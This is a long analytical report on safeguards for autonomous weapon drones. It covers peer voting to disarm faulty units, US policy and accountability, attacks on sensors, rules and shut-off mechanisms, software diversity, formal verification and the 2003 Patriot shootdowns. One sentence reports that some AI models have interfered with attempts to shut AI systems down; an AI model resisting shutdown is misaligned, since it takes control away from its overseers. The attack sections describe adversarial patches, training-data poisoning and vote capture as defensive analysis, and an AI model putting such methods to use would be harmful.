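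The moral objection to machines that choose to kill people applies only weakly to a machine that disarms another machine. But if the network mistakenly disarms a drone that is protecting soldiers, people could die, and *L* should reflect that.

In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, argues against requiring that a person always be able to deactivate a weapon. He gives the example of a dispenser that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armored vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. He calls a blanket requirement "neither realistic nor desirable" and warns that commanders might turn to less precise, unguided weapons, which nobody can recall either.

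Seconds may also be too little time for the munitions to vote on one another, so here the safeguards have to work before release. The argument is weaker for a drone that searches a town for half an hour. Work himself describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a flying weapon designed to travel up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers, or a larger area if the targets were closer. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it, because leaders considered the risk of hitting the wrong target too high. Work says a data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities. Peer disabling might be another solution for such weapons, although it also needs radio links, if only short ones.

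Designers who gave this job to language models would have to test the models carefully, because in published experiments some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut AI systems down.

### What official policies require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It contains three duties related to disabling:

- The weapon's controls must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.
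- If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.
- The department must design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The duty to provide deactivation procedures is not new. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already included it in almost the same words.

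A jammed drone that exceeds its limits cannot contact an operator, so it can only end the attack. But it has to detect the problem itself, and a hacked drone may not. The directive lists jamming and hacking among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for both. It neither requires nor forbids having weapons disable one another. It also allows some risk, since its goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds.

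Before the Pentagon fields most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the deactivation procedures are clear. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The design requirements would still apply, but the senior officials would not check whether the weapon meets them. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

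The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, extends a similar commitment to other countries. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not specify whether a person, the weapon itself or neighboring units should disengage or deactivate the system.

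The American directive is under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days of June 5, or by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum does not mention the 2023 declaration. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An off switch would satisfy that definition, but other remedies might too.

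The memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on. A manufacturer therefore could not keep its own shut-off, and a network would need a disabling mechanism that an enemy could not trigger.

Critics worry that the revision will weaken the existing duties. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update. Gallego (2026) says the directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination" and function as intended. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies.

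Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon memo had apparently already removed the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. That is hard to reconcile with the June memorandum, which treats the directive as still needing an update. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says more cautiously that Hegseth's January order implied the department would reassess earlier restraints.

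Congress may put part of the directive into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, provisions in the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. If the reports included wrongful shutdowns, they could supply the real error rates that the decision rule needs.

An international duty to deactivate faulty units is further away, because November's conference in Geneva did not produce the clear negotiating mandate the ICRC (2026) wanted.

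### Who answers for a mistake

Under Work's principles, responsibility for decisions about force cannot pass to a machine. If eleven drones vote to disarm the twelfth, investigators have to look for the people responsible for the vote. They would probably start with the commander who approved the thresholds and the engineers who estimated the error rates.

Suppose the network brings down a healthy drone over a street and the drone kills a pedestrian. The commander's decision may still have been reasonable if the evidence was strong and the danger to people below was low. It would be harder to defend if nobody had estimated that danger, or if the commander had let the network bring down drones over a crowded market based on one observer's report. If the observers' software raised far more false alarms than the manufacturer had reported, much of the blame would shift to the manufacturer.

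A failure to disable is more complicated. Work's principles require commanders to act if they get evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected or may be breaking the law, so a commander who ignores an alarm has failed in a clear duty. If jamming blocks the alarm, the important decisions are those made before launch, such as whether to let the group neutralize a warhead by itself. The commander should have to justify a decision not to delegate that power.

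The network may also work as intended and still leave a bad drone armed. With the thresholds in the earlier table, it would not neutralize the warhead of a drone with a 25 percent chance of being bad. If that drone then hit the hospital, the log would record that the network had calculated this risk and left the warhead armed. Investigators would need to ask whether the threshold was reasonable and whether the network had at least withheld permission to fire.

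Official rules address wrongful shutdowns less than wrongful attacks. Some work proposes requiring an investigation after any unintended attack on noncombatants, but a drone that lands in an empty field because of a false alarm would not trigger one. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Shooting down a healthy drone by mistake arguably fits that definition, but switching one off does not. Armies would have good reason to investigate both, since a network that often disables healthy drones is likely to disable one over people eventually.

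The requirement that companies have no power to disable military AI also affects who is responsible. A manufacturer that cannot shut down its weapon can hardly be blamed for leaving it on, although it could still be liable for a defect. The army would control the shut-off and have the duty to use it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that new rules should reach beyond individual human intent. Peer disabling illustrates why. Through a series of decisions, drones could disable a healthy unit that then falls on somebody, even though nobody intended harm and every machine followed its instructions.

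## Attacks and shared failures that defeat the safeguards

An enemy can attack what the drones perceive, the rules they hold, the vote, or the shut-off. Deceiving the sensors is probably easiest, because it requires no access to the drones' software or radio. The scheme can also fail without an attack if one fault affects every drone at the same time.

### Deceiving the sensors

A false emblem, like the red cross on the depot's roof, protects a lawful target. An enemy might also use a pattern to hide a hospital's real red cross, to get the hospital attacked and discredit the army that owns the drones.

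Galliott and Scholz reply that using a false emblem this way is perfidy, which the law of armed conflict forbids. They add that an army can compare marked sites with the Red Cross's information and use wide-area surveillance to look for crosses that suddenly appear. These checks work when planners have time to investigate, but a drone without a data link can only hold its fire, so some falsely marked depots would escape attack.

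They also consider an enemy who damages the check. They argue that the weapon doesn't need the check if the enemy does this in self-defense, because a protected object would not behave that way. That inference is risky in a town, where a soldier standing near a hospital may shoot at any drone that approaches.

The dispute over whether altered images can fool recognition software began with experiments on stop signs. In one, markings that looked like ordinary wear made a neural network read every stop sign as a 45-mph speed limit sign. Another team tested the same kind of signs on detectors, which have to find an object in a full image before naming it, and the detectors were right every time. Galliott and Scholz side with the second team because the first cropped the images by hand, doing part of the software's work. They find it hard to imagine a pattern that fools a detector at every angle,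 distance and light level, but they call for more research.

Attacks on traffic sign recognition can fool commercial cars, but the evidence suggests that most fail. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 test in which a subtly altered speed limit sign made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts to hide signs from four commercial car models without knowing how their software worked. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent on academic models.

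Wang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to memory. Once the cars detected a sign, they kept it in memory until they had passed it, so an attack had to hide the sign at every moment when the car could have detected it. Suppose the software checks for a sign ten times during an approach, and an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of hiding it each time. The attack has only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding the sign all ten times. Memory also makes it easier to fake a sign, because the car remembers the fake after detecting it once. A fake with a 10 percent chance of fooling each check has a 65 percent chance of fooling at least one.

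Weapon designers could use this difference by having a drone remember any protected emblem for the rest of its flight but require several detections before it accepts something as a military target. This would make it harder to trick the drone into attacking a hospital, but easier to protect a depot with a false cross.

Attackers do better when they know the software. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) designed patterns against the same classifier they were testing, then printed them and attached them to objects such as road signs and books. The patterns succeeded in 45 percent of photographs. Within one meter, the success rate fell from 63 percent when the camera faced the object almost directly to 0.2 percent at angles above 45 degrees. At one to three meters, the patterns still worked from steep angles, and beyond three meters the success rate was 20 to 25 percent. Digital tests can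 badly overstate the danger. Pasting the patterns into images digitally would have predicted 60 percent success in the close, steep views where the printed patterns almost never worked.

Two studies of vehicles seen from above reached different results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used full knowledge of an older detector to attack it, and a printed pattern on a car's roof cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal value. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found no detectable effect from printed decals. However, their data could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3 percent, which is above the 12.1 percent they had predicted from simulation.

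A universal pattern that hides hospitals from every drone therefore looks unlikely, but one designed against a particular drone is a realistic threat. Investigators in Ukraine were able to read the unencrypted memory of the Russian drones they recovered, and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone could study its recognition software in the same way. Encrypting the memory makes this harder. Replacing the recognition software regularly also helps, but the army then has to test each new version.

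None of these tests used a weapon's software. An attacker could also interfere earlier, by slipping altered images into the training data so that the trained software makes mistakes whenever a certain pattern appears. *AutoDetect* (2025) presents a way to find such images. It notes that the military field lacks representative datasets with physical patches, and it does not settle whether this kind of poisoning is a realistic threat there.

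### Changing the rules

An enemy who can rewrite a drone's rules does not need to feed its camera misleading images. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed how small the change to the rules can be. The experiment placed two humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons. One robot played a human who did not know which button brought a reward, and the other played a helper that had that information.

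About once a second, the helper predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It gave each result a score between 0 and 1, which was higher the farther somebody ended up from the wrong button. Let *q*(human) be the score for the human's final position and *q*(robot) the score for the helper's. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code, which set the score the helper had to maximize:

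| Version | Score to maximize | What the helper did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*(human) | Pointed out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q*(robot) | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | −*q*(human) | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

The experiment supports only the limited conclusion that a machine that can predict what will help people can also predict what will harm them, and that someone with access to its code can switch it from helping to harming with very little work. It does not establish Vanderelst and Winfield's broader claim that, without legislation, ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse. They had written the software and could edit it freely, so the result does not indicate how hard it would be for an outsider to gain access. A manufacturer who wants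 an unlawful weapon can also leave the check out.

The danger of tampering with a weapon's ethical check depends on the design. Deleting the check leaves a drone like one built without it. Reversing the check could be worse, because software that recognizes surrender or stores a map of hospitals gives the weapon information it would otherwise lack. This is another reason to prefer a separate component that can only block attacks. If somebody reversed its output, it would block lawful attacks and let unlawful ones through, but it still could not choose a target or start an attack.

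The basic defense is to require a valid signature on all software. Neupane and colleagues describe a 2015 case in which hackers remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee while somebody was driving it. The car did not verify signatures on new code, so the hackers could reprogram a chip that sent instructions to the steering and brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Requiring signatures makes the signing key a target, since anyone who steals it can alter every drone at once. A two-key rule like Arkin's reduces this risk but slows urgent updates.

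Vanderelst and Winfield mention a stronger measure, in which a robot must confirm its rules with a secure server and shuts down if it cannot. They doubt this would stop determined hackers. On a battlefield, it would also let anyone with a jammer shut down healthy drones. Attestation between neighboring drones avoids the distant server but still needs a working radio link.

Kott and colleagues suggest that any change to the rules might cause the software to destroy itself immediately, and perhaps the device it controls. An enemy could then destroy a drone by altering any rule, without needing to understand it, and a memory error could do the same. It would be safer for a drone with altered rules to disarm itself and reload the rules from a copy that can't be altered.

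### Capturing the vote

If only nearby units vote, an enemy can do a lot of damage with a few hacked drones. Moore and colleagues point out that an attacker with just enough compromised devices to win a local vote can move them around the network and expel the healthy devices in one area after another. Letting the whole group vote would prevent this, but distant drones have not observed the suspect and would have to rely on reports from others.

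An enemy who extracts the keys from one captured drone may also build many copies of it. The group can check for copies by looking for one identity that appears in two places at once, but Moore and colleagues note that this takes many signed messages, which are a heavy load for small devices. A fixed list of members keeps out invented identities but not copies of a real member.

False accusations can also waste time and battery power. Moore and colleagues simulated 1,000 devices, each with about 60 neighbors in radio range, using the scheme in which an accuser gives up its own place in the network. Two simultaneous accusations against the same device raised the workload by about 50 percent compared with one, and larger numbers raised it only by a small multiple. This threat is fairly minor compared with a hacked drone that behaves well until the decisive moment, as the evasive robots did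 in the voting experiments. Its neighbors have only a few seconds of misbehavior to judge.

### Triggering or blocking the shut-off

Every shut-off mechanism gives an enemy a new target. *Who controls the off switch?*, by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, examines this problem in household electricity meters that let a supplier cut off power remotely. In the worst case, an attacker takes over the control center, cuts power to millions of homes, and then changes the meters' keys so that the supplier cannot restore it. An enemy who gained the same control over a drone network could disarm it in seconds.

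Making the shut-off harder to trigger creates the opposite danger, because a bad drone may then stay armed. Suppose five drones watch each unit, and the network disarms it once a set number of them vote to do so. With the error rates of the 100-drone example and independent errors, the choice of that number has these effects:

| Votes needed | Healthy drone disarmed by accident, per check | Bad drone caught, per check | Hostile observers who can disarm a healthy drone | Hostile observers who can keep a bad drone armed |
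|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | Over 99.99% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.38% | Over 99.99% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.008% | 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 97.7% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 77.4% | 5 | 1 |

The accident rates assume that all five observers are healthy, and the last two columns give the number of hostile observers that guarantees that an attack succeeds. If *k* of *n* observers must agree, an enemy needs *k* hostile observers to disarm a healthy drone and *n* − *k* + 1 to protect a bad one. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so changing *k* makes one attack harder and the other easier. Adding observers helps against both attacks. With nine observers and five votes needed, an enemy would need five hostile observers for either attack, but nine drones would have to keep each unit in view.

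Separate thresholds for reversible and permanent steps also limit the damage hostile observers can do. If the network stopped a drone from firing after two votes but neutralized its warhead only after four, two hostile observers could pause a healthy drone but not disarm it permanently. If they could renew the pause indefinitely, though, the result would be much the same, so the network needs to limit how long a pause can last without new evidence.

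Voting among the drones cannot settle what a warhead should do when its communications are jammed, however many drones vote. If the warhead needs regular permission to stay armed, a jammer can disarm the whole group. If it stays armed until it receives a stop command, a jammer can protect a hacked drone by blocking the command. Over a town, requiring regular permission seems clearly better, because a failure then means missed targets. Soldiers who depend on the drones for protection may have good reason to disagree.

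Anderson lists four defenses for meters, and they suit drones to different degrees:

- **Shared control** requires several parties to approve a shut-off. It protects against one stolen key but takes longer and needs more working radio links.
- **A backup key**, stored offline, lets the owner regain control after an attack. It is useless within the 50 seconds of the hospital example, but it could save the rest of the fleet.
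- **A rate limit** caps the damage. If the network may disarm no more than two of twelve drones in ten minutes without human approval, an enemy who controls the vote can disarm only two. But if three drones are compromised, one stays armed.
- **A local override** lets people on the spot restore the power. This is a poor idea for a drone, because a hacked one could use the override to rearm itself.

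Anderson also warns about commands that have the same effect as a shut-off, such as a sudden price increase that uses up a customer's credit. An enemy could likewise disarm every drone by marking the whole town as a hospital on the map of protected sites. Letting any authorized officer add a site within seconds protects civilians but makes this attack easier. Designers could cap the area one officer may protect, though that would delay a real order to spare a large district.

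### When one cause misleads every observer

With three of five votes required and independent errors, the group makes about 0.008 wrongful exclusions each time it checks all 99 healthy drones in the example. A common-cause failure puts a floor under that number, however many drones vote. If a shared cause misleads all the observers of a given healthy drone in 1 percent of checks, the expected number becomes

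99 × 0.01 + 99 × 0.99 × 0.00008 ≈ 1.

Wrongful exclusions rise more than 100-fold, and the share of exclusions that are correct falls from 99 percent to about 50 percent. If the shared cause could occur independently at each of the 60 checks in a ten-minute flight, about 45 percent of healthy drones would be excluded at least once.

Shared causes of error also let bad drones go undetected. In the example, a single observer misses 5 percent of bad drones. If half of those misses come from a cause that affects every observer, the group will miss at least 2.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the errors are independent.

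An outdated map, a flaw in the recognition software, smoke over the target, or a false satellite navigation signal, for example, could mislead a whole group in this way. An enemy can also mislead the group on purpose. One painted pattern can deceive every camera that runs the same software, which lets the enemy decide the drones' vote without hacking any of them.

Identical decisions can be harmful even when no information is false. Kott and colleagues give the example of network gateways that slow traffic when it surges. This makes sense for one gateway, but if all of them do it in an emergency, the network slows just when people need it most. Drones that all hold fire or all retreat at the same signal would have the same weakness. Kott and colleagues recommend giving the units different decision logic, as people have.

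### Different software and different sensors

Engineers have long tried to get independent errors by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program, a method called N-version programming. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on 1 in 1,000 inputs, a two-out-of-three vote fails on about 3 in a million.

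In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version was tested a million times. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes their conclusion that, for this problem, the assumption of independence "does not hold". In a 1990 follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

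Separate versions can still be worth having. If 10 percent of each version's failures in the three-version example are common to all three, the vote fails on about 100 inputs in a million. This is more than 30 times as many as with independent errors, but only about a tenth as many as with a single version.

Cost used to be a major obstacle, since *N* versions cost roughly *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that AI has revived interest in the idea by making programs much cheaper to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) has AI agents write programs to the specification from the 1986 experiment. It makes the same point that correlated failures rule out the ideal case but don't make multiple versions useless. Versions from one AI model may share that model's tendencies, so a manufacturer should measure how often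 they fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents a way to measure this and applies it to twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages.

Separate versions do nothing about an error in the specification itself. If the rules leave out hospitals, every version will leave them out.

Using varied software and sensors looks more promising against deceptive patterns. The attacks that Wang and colleagues tested rarely worked on more than a few products, and Yuan and Zhang found that the same pattern affected two detectors differently as the view changed. A group with several kinds of recognition software would be harder to deceive all at once. Different sensors should help further, since a printed pattern that works against a color camera may not change a vehicle's heat or radar echo. But extra sensors add weight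 and cost, which matters for a cheap drone that flies only once. Drones with different sensors will also disagree more often, and some methods for excluding bad units count every disagreement as a report that a unit is faulty.

Diverse software also limits how many drones an enemy can hack through one flaw. If all twelve drones run the same program, one flaw can expose all of them. If there are three programs, each on four drones, a flaw in one program exposes four drones, but a group of twelve can tolerate only three when messages are unsigned. Using four programs, each on three drones, keeps the group within that limit, but the army then has more programs to maintain and a greater chance that at least one of them has a flaw.

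## Verifying that the constraints hold

An army that runs four programs in its drones instead of one has four programs to verify. For each program, it needs to answer three separate questions:

- Does the program obey its rules?
- Do the rules capture the law and the commander's orders?
- Is this program the one running in the fielded weapon?

Engineers can use mathematics to prove whether a program obeys its rules, but lawyers and commanders have to judge whether those rules are right. For example, engineers could prove that the ethical governor always follows its table of permitted damage, even though the table sometimes permits harm that the law forbids. Attestation can help show which program a drone has loaded.

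### Checking every possible run

Model checking is the most common automatic way to prove that a program obeys a rule. An engineer writes the rule as a logical formula, such as "the weapon never fires while a prohibition is true". A model checker then tests the formula in every state the program can reach, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample of the possible runs. If the formula fails, the model checker lists the steps that led to the failure.

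A model checker could find the flaw in the governor's override, which can let the weapon fire just after the governor withdraws its permission. The flaw depends only on whether the governor permits the attack, whether the override is on, and whether two people have authorized a forbidden attack. These conditions have eight possible combinations, which a model checker would test almost instantly.

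*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied the method to the consequence engine, the Bristol program that predicts the results of each action a robot could take. In the original experiments, a small robot drove toward a goal while other robots, standing in for humans, drove toward a hole. The robot could save a "human" by blocking its path, which made the "human" turn aside. It always succeeded when there was one human, but when there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

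The physical world has too many states for a model checker, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment as a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 percent chance of moving toward the hole. The engine first kept only the actions best for the humans, then narrowed those to the ones best for the robot. The robot chose whichever remaining action brought it closest to its goal.

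| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its goal | Proved |
| No human ever falls into the hole | Not provable, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human |
| If the robot detects that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that human does not fall | Proved for both humans |
| Probability of falling | 0 for human 1, about 72% for human 2 |

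The robot can therefore be proven to save any human it can safely reach, even though human 2 has a 72 percent chance of falling. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. The robot had no safe path to human 2, so the rule did not apply. Similarly, a rule that a weapon must never attack a building identified as a hospital would protect few people if the weapon rarely identified hospitals.

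The researchers also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine never selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole unless it predicts the same for every other action.

These proofs concern the engine's predictions, and the simulated environment supplied the information that a human was in danger. The engine looked only one action ahead and used priorities that people had set in advance.

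Researchers have since used model checking on other robots. Dennis and Fisher report a proof that Ethan, the system for unmanned aircraft, selects a plan that breaks an ethical principle only if all the other plans are worse. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies the tool from the 2015 study to a safety component for a ground robot. Neither project involved a weapon.

### Swarms of any size

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of robots. A robot on a 5-by-5 grid that can face four directions and has two modes of motion has 200 possible states. Twelve such robots together have up to 200¹² states, or about 4 × 10²⁷. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need more than 100 billion years to check them all. The size of the group may also change during a mission, as the enemy shoots drones down or reinforcements arrive.

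One solution relies on all the robots running the same program. Some programs have a cutoff, a group size *c* such that any property that holds for *c* robots also holds for every larger group. For these programs, engineers need to check only groups of 1 to *c* robots.

*Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, extended this approach to groups with faulty members. They studied Alpha, an algorithm that keeps a swarm together. A robot that has lost contact with its neighbors turns around, and when it regains contact it turns left or right at random. They let some robots develop faults at any moment. These robots could get stuck in one direction, miscount their neighbors or fail to change their mode of motion.

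The property required every healthy robot to know that it would keep regaining contact, however long the mission lasted. It held for swarms of any size when one robot in four could be faulty, but failed when one in three could be. For a group of twelve drones, the proof would cover three faulty ones.

A later tool calculates the tolerable share of faulty robots directly. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano found a cutoff of four robots for Alpha and two for robots that carry an object together. They report that the property first fails for Alpha when 33 percent of the robots are faulty, and for the carrying task when 50 percent are.

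Those percentages are less reassuring than they look, because the underlying theorem guarantees each threshold only to within 1/*d*, where *d* is a step size that the researchers set equal to the cutoff. For Alpha, the guarantee therefore covers only faulty shares below 1/3 − 1/4, or about 8 percent, although the earlier study had directly checked a faulty share of one in four. For the carrying task, the same calculation gives 1/2 − 1/2, or zero, so there is no guarantee. A larger *d* would give a tighter guarantee, but the tool would have to check larger groups, and checking Alpha already took 16 minutes with up to four robots.

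The method has other limits:

- No procedure can find a cutoff for every program, and the tool gives up when it does not find one.
- Random behavior makes the problem harder. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, note that no complete procedure exists for swarms whose robots act with set probabilities, and offer a partial one.
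- The proofs cover only the faults on the engineers' list. The model checker does consider the worst possible timing of those faults, which is useful against an adversary, but a hacked drone can also invent accusations or forge evidence.
- The properties concerned staying together or moving toward a target on a small grid. To verify a weapon network, engineers would have to model its targets, its votes and its shut-off as well.

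Drones can also verify part of their behavior in flight. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of such a method with eight small quadcopters. Each quadcopter calculates a box that contains every position it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcasts that box. If two boxes overlap, the drones treat this as a possible collision and take evasive action.

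Over 140 individual flights, including six with all eight drones, one check took about half a second on average, most of it spent on broadcasting. The size of the box depends on how long the computer can work on it. In one example, the boxes calculated with a limit of 0.001 seconds overlapped, which would have caused a false alarm. Raising the limit to 0.05 seconds gave tighter boxes that did not overlap.

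Designers could use the same calculation to check whether a drone could enter the margin around a hospital in the next few seconds. A drone could check its own box against a stored map without using its radio.

Outdoor tests like this are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on the control and verification of swarms and found that only 8 percent included any outdoor experiment and only 1 percent tested more than three aircraft outdoors. The first version of their own system failed on real hardware because the code was too slow and the radios were too unreliable for central control.

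### Is verification impossible in principle?

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no computer can always recognize the ethical choice, even when it has all the relevant information. They imagine a known saboteur who writes the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is harmless and detain her if it could ever send a train into a group of workers. No guard program can always make the right decision, even though the source code determines what it is.

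The argument rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no program can answer this for all programs:

1. Suppose a program *H* could always answer correctly.
2. Write a program *D* that reads the text of any program and uses *H* to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, *D* runs forever. If it is no, *D* stops.
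3. Run *D* on its own text. If *D* stops, then *H* must have answered that it runs forever, and if *D* runs forever, *H* must have answered that it stops. Either way *H* was wrong, so *H* cannot exist.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. Any program *P* can be built into a drone's software so that, when the drone receives a sensor record of length *n*, the software runs *P* for *n* steps and the drone attacks a hospital if *P* has stopped by then. The drone will attack a hospital on some record if and only if *P* eventually stops. An inspector who could always tell whether a drone's software might attack a hospital could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Englert and colleagues show that no inspector can always tell this even for software that always finishes quickly.

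This is one case of Rice's theorem, the more general result that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do (*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, 2026). A company that advertised a tool for determining whether any given weapon software is ethical would be making a false claim.

The proof is correct, but it covers all possible programs, and an army can limit itself to programs that can be checked. An inspector's tool can return "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell". If the army accepts only software that the tool has proved safe, it will reject some harmless programs but never accept one that breaks the rule the tool checked. Designers can make software much easier to prove safe by avoiding open-ended loops and keeping the number of states small, as the Naval Postgraduate School did with its mission orders.

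Englert and colleagues accept that algorithms can settle some cases. They would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons, but they recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is hard.

A real computer has finite memory, so in principle an inspector could examine all its states. In practice there are too many to check, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents.

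In their military example, drones land on suspicious vehicle convoys, check the software that steers the vehicles, and must use deadly force if and only if that software is malicious. As in the maximal design, the duty to attack creates much of the difficulty, because a weapon with only prohibitions could hold its fire whenever it was unsure.

The paper also warns that a government might cite the theorem to excuse a war crime as an unavoidable computer error. That would be a poor excuse, because the government would have chosen to deploy software that nobody could check.

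A more practical obstacle to proof is that nobody knows how to define "ambulance" mathematically. Engineers can prove that a drone holds its fire when its recognition software reports an ambulance, but without an exact definition they cannot prove that the software will recognize every ambulance. They have to rely mainly on testing to check the software.

### What testing can establish

Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability *p* of attacking something protected in each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance equal to 5 percent:

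(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, about ten of every 100,000 attacks would be wrongful.

The weapon also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets the standard, failing on average once in 10,000 trials, has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance.

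The safeguards need tests too. In the earlier example, a vote by three of five independent observers wrongly excludes a healthy drone in about 0.008 percent of checks. Confirming that the rate is no higher would take about 37,500 checks without a wrongful exclusion. The Golden Horde program dropped twelve bombs in three flights, so testing on this scale has to happen mostly in simulation, and the results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

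The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Running 100 scenes 300 times each does not give 30,000 independent trials. A new environment can also change the failure rate greatly. Suppose a drone fails once in 100,000 attacks in clear weather and once in 100 in fog, but the engineers tested it only in clear weather. If 5 percent of its attacks take place in fog, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 2,000.

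The inference fails against an adversary, because an enemy does not choose situations at random. If one painted pattern makes the drone attack a hospital, that pattern might never appear in 30,000 trials, but the enemy can use it every time. Random trials can also miss hidden code. Suppose a saboteur has programmed a drone to misbehave after receiving one particular 32-bit number. The chance that 30,000 random inputs include that number is about 7 in a million. Proofs and inspections of the code are much better suited to finding such triggers. Engineers can also hire people to attack the weapon, but if they fail, it shows only that those people did not find a way in.

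### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air defense system, had been in service for almost two decades when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. It could identify targets and fire automatically, although a crew supervised it and could intervene to stop it. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In both cases, the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

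A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's criteria for recognizing radar-seeking missiles covered many types from around the world, which made them broader than the threat from Iraq required. The jet's identification signal was probably not working. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so it received less information from other units. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to trust the system.

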